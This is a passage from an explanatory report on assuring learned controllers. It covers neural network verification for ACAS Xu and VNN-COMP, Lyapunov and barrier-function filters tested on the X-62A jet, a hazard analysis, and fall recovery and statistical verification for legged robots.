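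Bak and Tran's method works backwards from a collision. It starts with every arrangement in which the aircraft are at the same height and within 500 feet of each other. For each possible advisory, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then runs the networks to check whether they would have given that advisory there. If so, it steps back another second. A chain of these steps that reaches a separation of more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km), where the system is not yet active, is a complete encounter that ends in a collision. If every chain ends before reaching that distance, the system is safe. To keep the number of situations finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

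The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind and the drone was already moving out of its path, but the system turned the drone back into that path. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At the moment of the switch, the intruder's bearing jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite extremes of the network's input. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

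Random simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. In encounters where the vertical separation was shrinking, it produced an average of 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulations, or about one in 21 million. Even 150 million simulations found no collision in which the drone was flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

Bak and Tran proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, in a proof that covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The result is narrow because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises. It also applies only to the networks with rounded inputs, and the proof checks for collisions only once a second. Bak and Tran suggest that a certified system could keep the rounding, since the network would then behave like a large lookup table that engineers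 can check entry by entry.

An earlier study of Horizontal CAS, a simpler system related to ACAS Xu, used a method that can account for sensor uncertainty, inexact turns and pilot delay. According to Bak and Tran, that analysis took 227 processor-hours for smaller networks and a single pair of speeds.

### Faster verifiers and larger networks

Most of the leading verifiers now rely on bound propagation, which also works on the small network above. For x between −0.4 and 0.4, the line 0.5x + 0.2 is never below ReLU(x), and −0.5x + 0.2 is never below ReLU(−x). Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 0.4, which proves the property without splitting the problem. In a larger network, the verifier carries such lines from layer to layer on a graphics processor and splits the problem only when the resulting bounds are too loose.

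The annual competition for these tools shows how much faster they have become. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The set includes the property 7 problem on which Reluplex had run out of time. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had these results on a selection of the benchmarks:

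| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft from generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Judging the distance of a vehicle in generated images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
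| Classifying small photographs (vision transformer) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifying traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the problems unsettled for transformers about two thousand times smaller. The range of inputs matters, and some of the 18 properties allowed only a single pixel to change. The type of unit also matters, since transformers contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLU.

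A verifier is itself software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, the runner-up, gave none, although Bak and a colleague had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof with its result, so that a separate program can check the result.

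### Lyapunov functions

Bak and Tran had to follow each encounter second by second. For some systems, a Lyapunov function makes this unnecessary. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl is one example. Friction drains this energy, and only a marble at rest at the bottom has none left to lose, so we know the marble will end up there without calculating its path.

A Lyapunov function V assigns an energy-like number to every state x of a controlled system. It has to satisfy three conditions:

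V = 0 at the target state

V(x) > 0 at every other state

V(next state) < V(x) at every state except the target

Each condition concerns at most one step, so a verifier can check it much as it checks a property of a single decision. If all the conditions hold wherever V is below some value c, a system that starts in that region stays there for all later steps and settles at the target. A barrier function is a related certificate that shows only that the system never enters an unsafe region.

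For a drone with a learned controller, a suitable V is hard to find by hand, so researchers train a second network to serve as V. Training doesn't guarantee that the conditions hold everywhere, so the verifier has to check them. The drone-stability problems in the table are checks of this kind. Each covers a ring of states between two values of V, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of them. The benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network that approximates them. The proofs therefore apply to that approximation, just as the stability margins of a PID loop apply to the plant model.

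### Properties for camera images

ACAS Xu takes distances, angles and speeds as inputs, whereas a camera supplies thousands or millions of pixel values. The main objection to relying on formal verification for self-driving cars is therefore that there is no formal specification of which pixel values show a pedestrian.

Engineers can specify local robustness for images, but often only for tiny changes. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a classifier for indoor robots gives the same answer when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 problems. These proofs are very little evidence of how well the classifier will handle an object seen from a new angle.

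Part of the problem becomes tractable if engineers separate perception from control. Let d be the true distance to an obstacle and d̂ the perception network's estimate. They assume a limit ε on the error:

|d̂ − d| ≤ ε

They then prove that the vehicle is safe for every estimate within that limit. Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop and the error is at most 2 metres. If the controller brakes as soon as the estimate falls to 27 metres, the car will always be braking by the time the true distance is 25 metres. A verifier can check a learned controller over the whole range of possible estimates in the same way.

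This proof is only as reliable as the value of ε. An engineer can support that value by training a generative network to produce a camera image from a distance and a few numbers describing the surroundings, then connecting it to the perception network. The combined network has only a few inputs, each with a known range, so the engineer can require the estimated distance to stay close to the true one. The vehicle-distance problems in the table use this method, and α,β-CROWN found violations in 12 of the 21. The taxiing problems use a similar generator in place of the aircraft's camera, but check the steering command instead of a distance.

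A successful proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a limit of 2 metres does not cover a network that misses a pedestrian altogether. Developers still need evidence from real roads that the error stays within ε. That evidence is statistical and has the same difficulties as counting failure-free miles, but the proof at least gives developers a definite quantity to measure.

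Another approach defines the safety property without referring to camera images. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides a robot's policy into two parts. A large pretrained model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small safety network. In the paper's indoor robot, this network also receives 11 lidar distances and outputs the final action. It has only two layers of 32 units each, so a verifier can analyse it.

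A typical property forbids moving forward when the lidar shows an obstacle close ahead. It must hold for every list of numbers the large model could send, so it doesn't depend on that model interpreting the scene correctly. The verifier identifies the regions of the input range where the safety network satisfies the property. Elsewhere, a runtime shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. With the shield in place, Corsi and colleagues recorded no safety violations in their three simulated settings. They also ran the indoor policy on a physical robot without retraining it.

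They guarantee, with a stated probability, that violations make up no more than a stated fraction of the certified region. A robot that spends much of its time in that fraction could still fail often, and their bound on the failure rate allows for this. The lidar also limits which properties can be expressed. Its eleven distance readings are enough to specify that a robot must not drive into a wall, but not that it must wait for someone about to step into its path.

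## The X-62A aircraft: limiting a learned controller in flight

The robot that Corsi and colleagues built relied on a runtime shield wherever their verifier had found no proof. The US Air Force has taken this approach much further with the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 fighter jet. Since late 2022, it and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, have let learned controllers fly the aircraft. The Air Force claims the X-62A is safe to fly with these networks, though nobody has proved the networks themselves safe, because other systems and a pilot limit what a bad command can do.

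The X-62A belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, from a Cessna to a Boeing 747, so engineers have long used it to test unproven control systems. In *The AI Test Force*, Prince quotes James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, who says machine learning needs such an aircraft because learned algorithms are hard to scrutinise and may produce different outcomes on the same task. He wants a well-protected place to test them before anyone uses them elsewhere.

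### Safety trips and a safety pilot

During a test, the network takes in the aircraft's speed, altitude, attitude and other measurements and outputs commands, such as a roll rate. A separate system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to an onboard safety pilot. The pilot can also disengage the network at any time. According to The Air Current, engineers first proved the trips in the late 1990s and left them unchanged in 2022, when they added the computing power to run neural networks.

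*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists quantities that such a system can monitor, including airspeed, roll rate, the position of the control surfaces and how fast they move, and load factor, which is the force on the aircraft and its crew in multiples of gravity (g). The limits confine an experiment to a smaller range of flight than the F-16 can handle, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover.

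The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that after a safety trip things "still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". He also said that all of these flight tests had a "low risk" rating, meaning they were no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16. The rating applies to the aircraft with its safety trips and crew, and would not carry over to the same network in an aircraft without them.

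### The flights of 2022 and 2023

The first networks flew under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which used simulated dogfights as a demanding test of autonomy. Developers trained them with reinforcement learning over billions of simulated runs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so a network could win with manoeuvres that would have broken a real aircraft. The developers added the rule before the live flights. If they had forgotten, a trip on load factor could still have protected the aircraft.

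By February 2023, a learned controller had flown the X-62A for more than 17 hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the programme totalled 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in less than a year. Crews sometimes loaded a new version after take-off. The team could change the software this quickly because the safety trips did not depend on which network was flying. Under DO-178C, each change would need new evidence, so development would be much slower.

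In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Kohler writes that during these engagements the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the network. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that crews didn't have to take control from the network in the earlier flights either.

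Both statements are about pilots who chose not to step in. Neither covers how often the automatic trips disengaged a network, which would better measure how close the networks came to the limits. The sample is also small. By the formula for failure-free miles, 21 flights without a failure give 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of flights would fail, and even that assumes the software didn't change between flights.

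### Runtime assurance

The safety trips are an example of runtime assurance. Its standard form is the Simplex architecture, which has a primary controller that is not fully verified, a verified backup controller, a monitor that watches for danger, and a switch between the two. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that the primary controller can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person.

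Ordinary F-16s carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), but their primary controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

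Engineers distinguish three designs by how the mechanism steps in:

- A switching design flies a planned safety manoeuvre and returns control as soon as the danger has passed. If the primary controller then heads straight back towards the limit, control can flick to and fro, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers.
- A latched design keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS holds its pull-up until the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain.
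- A filtering design adjusts the primary controller's command by as little as safety requires, so the primary controller keeps some influence throughout.

The main advantage of all three is that engineers can verify the safety mechanism without analysing the primary controller. Verification does not get harder when the network grows, and engineers need not repeat it when the network changes. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe runtime assurance, in their 2021 tutorial, as a near-term route to certification for learned controllers. They also warn that the mechanism should add to confidence in the primary controller and cannot replace it.

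Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off and might do so if it intervened too readily, so its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots turn it off. To find out what pilots would consider needless, the designers had them dive at the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began within the last 1.5 seconds in which it could still succeed.

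### Choosing the closest safe command

A filter needs a precise test of whether a situation is safe, and it is not enough to check that nothing has gone wrong yet. The tutorial's example is a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but no command can now prevent the crash. The test has to include the distance the car needs to stop:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and a is the maximum braking deceleration. The term v²/(2a) is the stopping distance, so h is the distance left over. The car can stop in time as long as h is at least zero. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with 5 m/s² of braking, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, h is 10 metres and the car is safe.

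For their wingman aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues use a filter that chooses the command u closest to the network's command u_des while satisfying every one of M barrier constraints:

minimise ‖u_des − u‖²

subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, M

Each constraint BCᵢ comes from one safety limit and depends on the current state x and the command. It is built from a function h like the one for the car, which engineers call a control barrier function:

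BC = dh/dt + α(h)

The first term is the rate of change of h. The second is zero when h is zero and grows with h. Therefore h can fall quickly far from the limit, but only slowly close to it and not at all at the limit.

For the car, let u be the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance changes at the rate vu/a, so dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a). With the simple choice α(h) = h, in metres per second, the constraint becomes:

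u ≤ a(h/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Commands that the filter leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | Acceleration up to 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | Constant speed or any braking |
| 50 m | 10 m | Braking of at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | Full braking, 5 m/s² |

If the network commands a constant speed at 50 metres, the filter instead sends the closest command that satisfies the constraint, which is to brake at 2.5 m/s². If the network is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter passes its command through unchanged. Full braking satisfies the constraint whenever h is zero or more, so a car that starts out safe always has a safe command available.

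All of this depends on the value of a. If the road is wet and the brakes can manage only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop. The filter still uses 5 m/s², so it calculates that there are 10 metres to spare when the car is 30 metres short. Even if the car then brakes as hard as the surface allows, it will hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). The proof is correct, but its guarantee does not apply because it is based on a dry road. An error in the measured distance can have the same effect.

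Designers can allow for such errors by assuming the worst case. A filter designed for braking at 2.5 m/s² would be safe on the wet road, but would also keep the car below 15.8 m/s at 50 metres on a dry one, where 20 m/s is safe. A wider margin for error therefore causes more needless interventions, the problem that worried the designers of Auto GCAS.

### A barrier-function system on the X-62A

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it needs some other safe alternative. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used a level turn of 180 degrees. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current position and checks whether the aircraft would stay within its limits until the turn was complete. The smallest margin along the simulated path serves as h. Guardrails then blends two commands:

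u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

The designer sets β, which determines how early the system acts. The pilot has control far from any limit, where λ is close to zero, and the aircraft flies the backup turn at the limit, where λ is 1. This method is simpler to compute than a search for the closest safe command because it does not require the rate of change of h.

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024, in five flights with 14 test points. They limited the aircraft to altitudes between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, load factors between 0.2 and 4 g, and the area inside a geofence (a boundary on the map). A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break these limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the altitude limits and the geofence each time, including in a ten-minute test with repeated attempts.

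The load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced this limit by capping the command, on the assumption that the aircraft would approach the commanded value smoothly, without overshooting. The real aircraft's response is more complicated, and the model also left out wind and treated the aircraft as a single point. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that their safety assurances depend on this model, and they suggest a wider margin or a more detailed model to remove the overshoot.

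The aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A steeper blend would have reduced the motion by leaving the pilot with less control, but the team preferred to keep the pilot's authority. They also found that Guardrails began to act rather far from the floor.

These flights are good evidence that a barrier-function system can restrain a determined pilot in a full-size jet, but weaker evidence that it can restrain a network, which might push against the limits in ways no pilot would try. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) covers that case only in simulation. A network trained by reinforcement learning flew a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and the runtime assurance system had to steer it clear.

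### A hazard analysis for a hypothetical test

A filter can also fail because of the sensors, software and people around it. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues looked for such failures in "Have Leash", a hypothetical flight test they invented for the purpose. Their results are design requirements.

In the imagined test, a network flies a wingman aircraft, either the X-62A or a Learjet, into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a person. A filter keeps the two aircraft apart and inside a geofence. The envelope monitor, with its safety trips, backs up the filter, and a safety pilot backs up the monitor.

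The team used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The team identified five kinds of loss, from a death to a failed mission, and six hazards, such as flying too close to another aircraft. Analysts then draw a diagram of every command and piece of feedback between people and machines. For each one, they ask whether it would be dangerous to send it, to leave it out, to send it too early or too late, or to continue it for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could arise and write a requirement to prevent it.

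An unsafe command from the network turned out to be one entry in a long list. Many of the others would defeat the filter even if its mathematics were correct:

| What could go wrong | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A position report is wrong | The filter checks inputs against recent values and the aircraft's limits, and alerts the pilot to unreasonable ones |
| One component sends speed in feet per second and the next expects knots | The filter's output uses the expected units and format |
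| The filter's calculation takes too long | The filter finishes within part of its allotted time |
| No safe command exists | The filter alerts the pilot |
| The crew turn the filter back on when the aircraft is already outside the geofence | The controls check for this and warn the crew first |
| The filter sends nothing | Control passes to the safety pilot |

The most serious case for the theory is when no safe command exists. A barrier constraint can keep an aircraft safe only if the aircraft starts in a safe state. If a test begins too close to the geofence, or if someone moves the geofence in flight, every available command may break a limit. Because of this analysis, the team added a check on the starting position before each test.

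The network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same report of the aircraft's state, so one bad sensor could make all three fail. Only the safety pilot has an independent source of information, the view out of the window. The safety argument therefore depends on some of the test's ground rules. Have Leash would take place in daylight and clear weather, with no hostile interference, and the pilot would have to end the test after losing sight of the lead aircraft for too long.

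The filter has no information about jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft, so it might steer the wingman into that air while avoiding a collision. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot to handle this. They also leave open how far apart the filter's limits and the envelope monitor's limits should be. If the gap is too small, a correct action by the filter could set off a safety trip and end the test. STPA does not estimate how likely any of these failures is, and the team describes its requirements as early work.

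### Flights in 2025 and 2026

In a project called Have Remy, the Test Pilot School flew at least five more learned controllers in about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025. Aerospace America reports that the crew took over when a controller had finished its task or exceeded its safety parameters. The controllers mostly flew as they had in simulation, but one turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Limits on speed and load factor can keep such a manoeuvre from damaging the aircraft, but they do not make it predictable to the crew or nearby pilots.

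Two further programmes flew in April 2026, though the Air Force disclosed them only on August 4. In HAVE HEAT, a learned controller used an infrared sensor to guide the X-62A towards another aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. HAVE HOLIDAYS is more directly relevant to assurance. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) explains that the programme tested safety rules meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking operational limits set by its users. The programme also put an outside developer's controller on the aircraft. If such rules work for any controller, a user could restrict one without access to its training or its weights. Kohler does not report how often the rules took effect or whether they always worked.

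The Air Force is also moving learned controllers beyond the X-62A, its one specially protected jet. DARPA (2026) announced in July 2026 that a learned controller was flying an F-16 from a group of converted fleet aircraft, with a person supervising. These aircraft are closer to the ones the Air Force would use in service, so testing them will provide better evidence of whether the protection can work outside a research aircraft.

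AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target, whereas the HAVE HEAT controller responded to a live sensor. Unlike a simulated position, which is exact by construction, a measured position can be late, wrong or missing. Such errors can make a filter that keeps two aircraft apart less reliable, because it depends on an estimate of the other aircraft's position.

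The problem is greater on a street, where the estimate may come from camera images. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still propose a Simplex design for such systems in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They want perception software to report its uncertainty, and to output "unknown" when it cannot tell what is there, so that the monitor can respond to high uncertainty as well as to danger. But software that misses a pedestrian may report no uncertainty, and a driverless taxi has no safety pilot who could see the pedestrian.

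## Walking robots outdoors: training for rough ground and falls

A walking robot has no safety pilot either, but it can usually fall without serious harm, so engineers can let its controller fail on the real machine, find out why, and train it again. Much of the published evidence comes from ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Researchers at ETH Zurich have published papers on learned walking with ANYmal since 2019.

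### Training in simulation

ANYmal has 12 joints. A learned policy, which is a neural network, outputs a target angle for each joint many times a second. A classical PD controller (a PID controller without the integral term) then drives the motors to move the joints towards those angles.

Reinforcement learning takes hundreds of millions of time steps, and half-trained policies thrash about, so researchers train in simulation. No simulator matches the robot exactly. Engineers can make the simulator more accurate. They can also use domain randomisation, which varies the simulated masses, friction and other properties during training so that the policy has to work across a range of values that should include the real robot's.

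In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a controller on 30 simulated versions of a robot, with masses that varied by up to 15% and centres of mass that moved by up to 2 cm. Each joint contains gears, a spring and layers of software whose delays are nearly impossible to model by hand, so the team recorded less than four minutes of movement on the real robot and trained a small network to predict the torque each joint would produce. The network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for an idealised motor model that responds instantly.

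The robot needed that accuracy to walk. When the team trained walking policies with the idealised motor, or with a hand-built model they had tuned for more than a week, the robot could not take a single step without falling. The rest of the training was the same, so varying the masses did not make up for incorrect delays.

For rough ground, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, wanted a policy that used only joint sensors and an inertial sensor, which measures the body's motion. Such a policy failed to learn to walk when trained directly by reinforcement learning. They first trained a "teacher" with information that only a simulator can supply, including the exact shape of the ground around each foot, the friction and any outside push. A "student" network then learned to imitate the teacher from the last two seconds of sensor readings.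 Those readings change when a foot slips or catches, so the student can partly infer the information the teacher was given.

The simulated ground consisted of hills, steps and stairs. A program kept adjusting it so that the current policy succeeded between 50% and 90% of the time. When the terrain was chosen at random instead, much of it was too hard to learn from, and the resulting teacher policy did markedly worse.

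### Field trials of 2020 and 2022

Lee and colleagues' simulator contained only rigid ground, but robots using the student policy walked through mud, snow, rubble, streams and thick vegetation. In a forest, an earlier hand-designed controller often failed on loose branches and mud, while the learned controller never did. The learned controller also controlled two robots through four 60-minute missions in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, an underground search contest, without a failure. A robot using it could still climb a 13.4 cm step while carrying 10 kg, almost a quarter of its weight, although the team had never simulated that load.

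This policy uses no camera or lidar, so the robot can sense the ground only by touching it. Lee and colleagues write that the robot will walk off a cliff if someone commands it to.

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) added a height map built from lidar or depth cameras. Such maps are often wrong outdoors. Snow can leave them blank, soft plants look solid, and an overhanging branch appears as a tall obstacle. The team therefore corrupted the map during training: 60% of episodes had ordinary noise, 30% had large offsets, and 10% had so much noise that the map was useless. The student learned how much to rely on the map versus its legs. When the team covered the real robot's sensors, the robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed.

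With the map, the robot could reliably climb steps up to 30.5 cm high, whereas under the earlier policy it began to struggle at 20 cm. On the Etzel, a Swiss mountain, ANYmal walked a 2.2 km route with 120 metres of ascent and slopes of up to 38%. It took 78 minutes, two more than a hiking planner's estimate for people. It did not fall, though the team stopped it to reattach a shoe and change batteries. Four robots with the same controller covered more than 1,700 metres in the Subterranean Challenge, also without a fall.

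The results were remarkable for their time, but the distances are short. By the formula for failure-free miles, 2.2 km without a fall gives 95% confidence only that the robot falls less than once every 730 metres or so, even if every metre counts as an independent test. Other deployments over several seasons, also without falls, strengthen the case. None of them included adversarial tests, in which someone deliberately tries to make the controller fail.

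Miki and colleagues report that the robot might step off a narrow cliff, because its sensors cannot detect the ground beyond the edge and the policy treats the surface as continuous.

### Learning to get up

The older way to right a fallen robot is to replay a fixed sequence of joint movements. The sequence works from the poses its designer planned for but may fail from others, such as when the legs are stuck under the body.

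Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter (2019), in *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ANYmal to recover from any pose. They generated starting positions by dropping the simulated robot from half a metre with its joints at random angles. The training score penalised the robot most for not being upright, and less for hard impacts, self-collisions and abrupt movements. They also varied the masses by up to 10%, shifted the body's centre of mass by up to 3 cm and randomly chose a coefficient of friction between 0.8 and 2.0.

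The result was a policy that turned the robot upright into a sitting position. Separate policies handled standing up and walking, because a single policy trained on all three tasks slipped often and moved awkwardly. A fourth network, the behaviour selector, chose one of these policies 50 times a second. Its inputs included the body's orientation, the joint angles, the commanded speed, the body's estimated height and its own previous choice. The team trained it last, with a score that rewarded following the walking command while staying upright and using little power. A robot on its back can score well only by getting up first, so the selector learned to sit the robot up, stand it and then walk, although nobody had programmed that order.

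The team had also written selection rules by hand. These worked fairly well, but in one case they triggered the standing policy at a bad moment and the robot fell. Checking the joint angles first would have prevented that fall, but each such case would need another rule.

The learned selector's weakness was its dependence on the height estimate. ANYmal's usual estimator assumes that the feet are on the ground, so it can be badly wrong when the robot is lying down. The selector therefore sometimes switched to walking while the robot was still on the floor, and in one test the robot jumped up and hit itself. The team trained another network to estimate the height from the joint angles and the direction of gravity, which solved the problem on flat ground.

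They then ran 50 tests from poses on the ground and 50 in which they disturbed a standing or walking robot. ANYmal fell more than 100 times and failed to recover three times, a success rate above 97%. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence. Self-righting failed when a joint turned through a full circle or more, which hardly ever happened in training. The team proposed fixing this by subtracting the full turn from the joint reading. They had trained and tested the controller only on flat ground and expected it to fail on steep or rough ground.

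### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved to humanoids and harder surroundings, and still uses fixed get-up sequences as the comparison. The Unitree G1, a humanoid that several teams use, comes with such a sequence. In *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, that sequence succeeded only when the robot lay face up on flat ground. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) adds that engineers have to tune such sequences laboriously for each robot, and instead trains one policy on seven simulated humanoids.

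Some policies now cover the whole course of a fall. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) describes a G1 humanoid robot that tries to keep its balance, softens the impact if it cannot, and then gets up. The robot stayed on its feet when its motors produced no torque for half a second, and it got up from a slippery floor while carrying 2.7 kg.

*ReLoco* (2026) combines walking and recovery in one policy, so the robot no longer needs a separate selector. Its developers disturbed a standing humanoid 47 times. The robot kept its balance in five trials and fell and got up in 34. The other eight ended when the hardware's impact protection cut in. The policy recovered from every fall that impact protection did not interrupt, but the robot ended up standing after only 39 of the 47 disturbances (83%). Getting up took an average of 2.1 seconds from its back and 3.0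 seconds from its front. In 20 further trials during walking or running, again excluding impact-protection events, the robot kept or resumed its commanded motion every time, though only four of those trials included a complete fall.

In *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026), an armless robot with wheeled legs stood up in all 15 outdoor trials. Fifteen trials without a failure support a claim of only about 82% reliability at 95% confidence.

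Getting up from under clutter is harder than getting up on open ground. In *ROOF* (2026), a G1 humanoid robot had to get up from beneath boards, boxes, a table and other objects within 20 seconds and then stand for three seconds. It succeeded in every attempt on open ground but in only 95 of 150 attempts under obstacles (63%). It could push a board or a case aside and roll out from under the table, but it usually failed when a ladder under a board caught one of its limbs.

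### Why falls are easier to study than crashes

All of these teams could cause the failure they wanted to study. For *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026), the testers pushed the robot with its policy switched off and activated the policy only once the robot had tilted by 20 degrees, so every trial began with a real fall. Developers of driverless cars cannot stage real collisions with pedestrians to test their software, so they must wait for rare events or rely on simulations and dummies.

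Success is also easier to define than in driving. A robot has recovered if it is upright within 20 seconds, whereas the right response to a near-collision depends on what everyone else on the road does. A failed trial usually does little harm, so engineers can repeat it, find the cause and work out a fix, as they did for ANYmal's over-rotated joints.

This advantage depends on where the robot falls. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* reports that some successful recoveries involved unsafe contact between the robot's upper body and its surroundings, and concludes that the recovery rate alone is not an adequate measure of fall safety. A fall from a cliff may destroy the robot, and a fall onto a person is a matter for robot safety standards.

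### Statistical verification of a trained policy

Field trials and kick tests cover whatever situations the testers happen to create. In statistical verification, testers define a range of situations in advance, simulate a random sample of them, and calculate how confident they can be that failures are rare. A falsification search that finds no failures does not establish an upper limit on how common they are.

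In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) applied the method to two standard problems. In the cart-pole problem, a cart moves along a rail to balance a pole upright. Its state is described by four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn). In the second problem, a quadrotor drone, whose state is described by twelve numbers, flies to a target and hovers.

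The team began with a simplified linear model and a classical linear controller. For these they calculated an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of states:

sᵀPs ≤ 1

Here s is the list of numbers describing the state, measured from the target, and the matrix P sets the length and direction of the ellipsoid's axes. The quantity sᵀPs is a Lyapunov function for the linear model, so every run that starts inside the ellipsoid, the mathematically certified region, settles safely at the target.

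Next, they trained a neural network on starting states from this region and tested it on new ones. Each test run drew a random starting state and, for one version of the policy, random sensor and motor noise. A run failed if the system broke a limit, such as a pole angle of 0.8 radians, or scored below a set level. They added failed runs to the training set, trained again and restarted the test. Once a policy passed, they lengthened one axis of the ellipsoid and repeated the process. If no policy could pass in the larger region, they went back to the last policy that had passed and fixed that axis at its previous length. They stopped when every axis was fixed.

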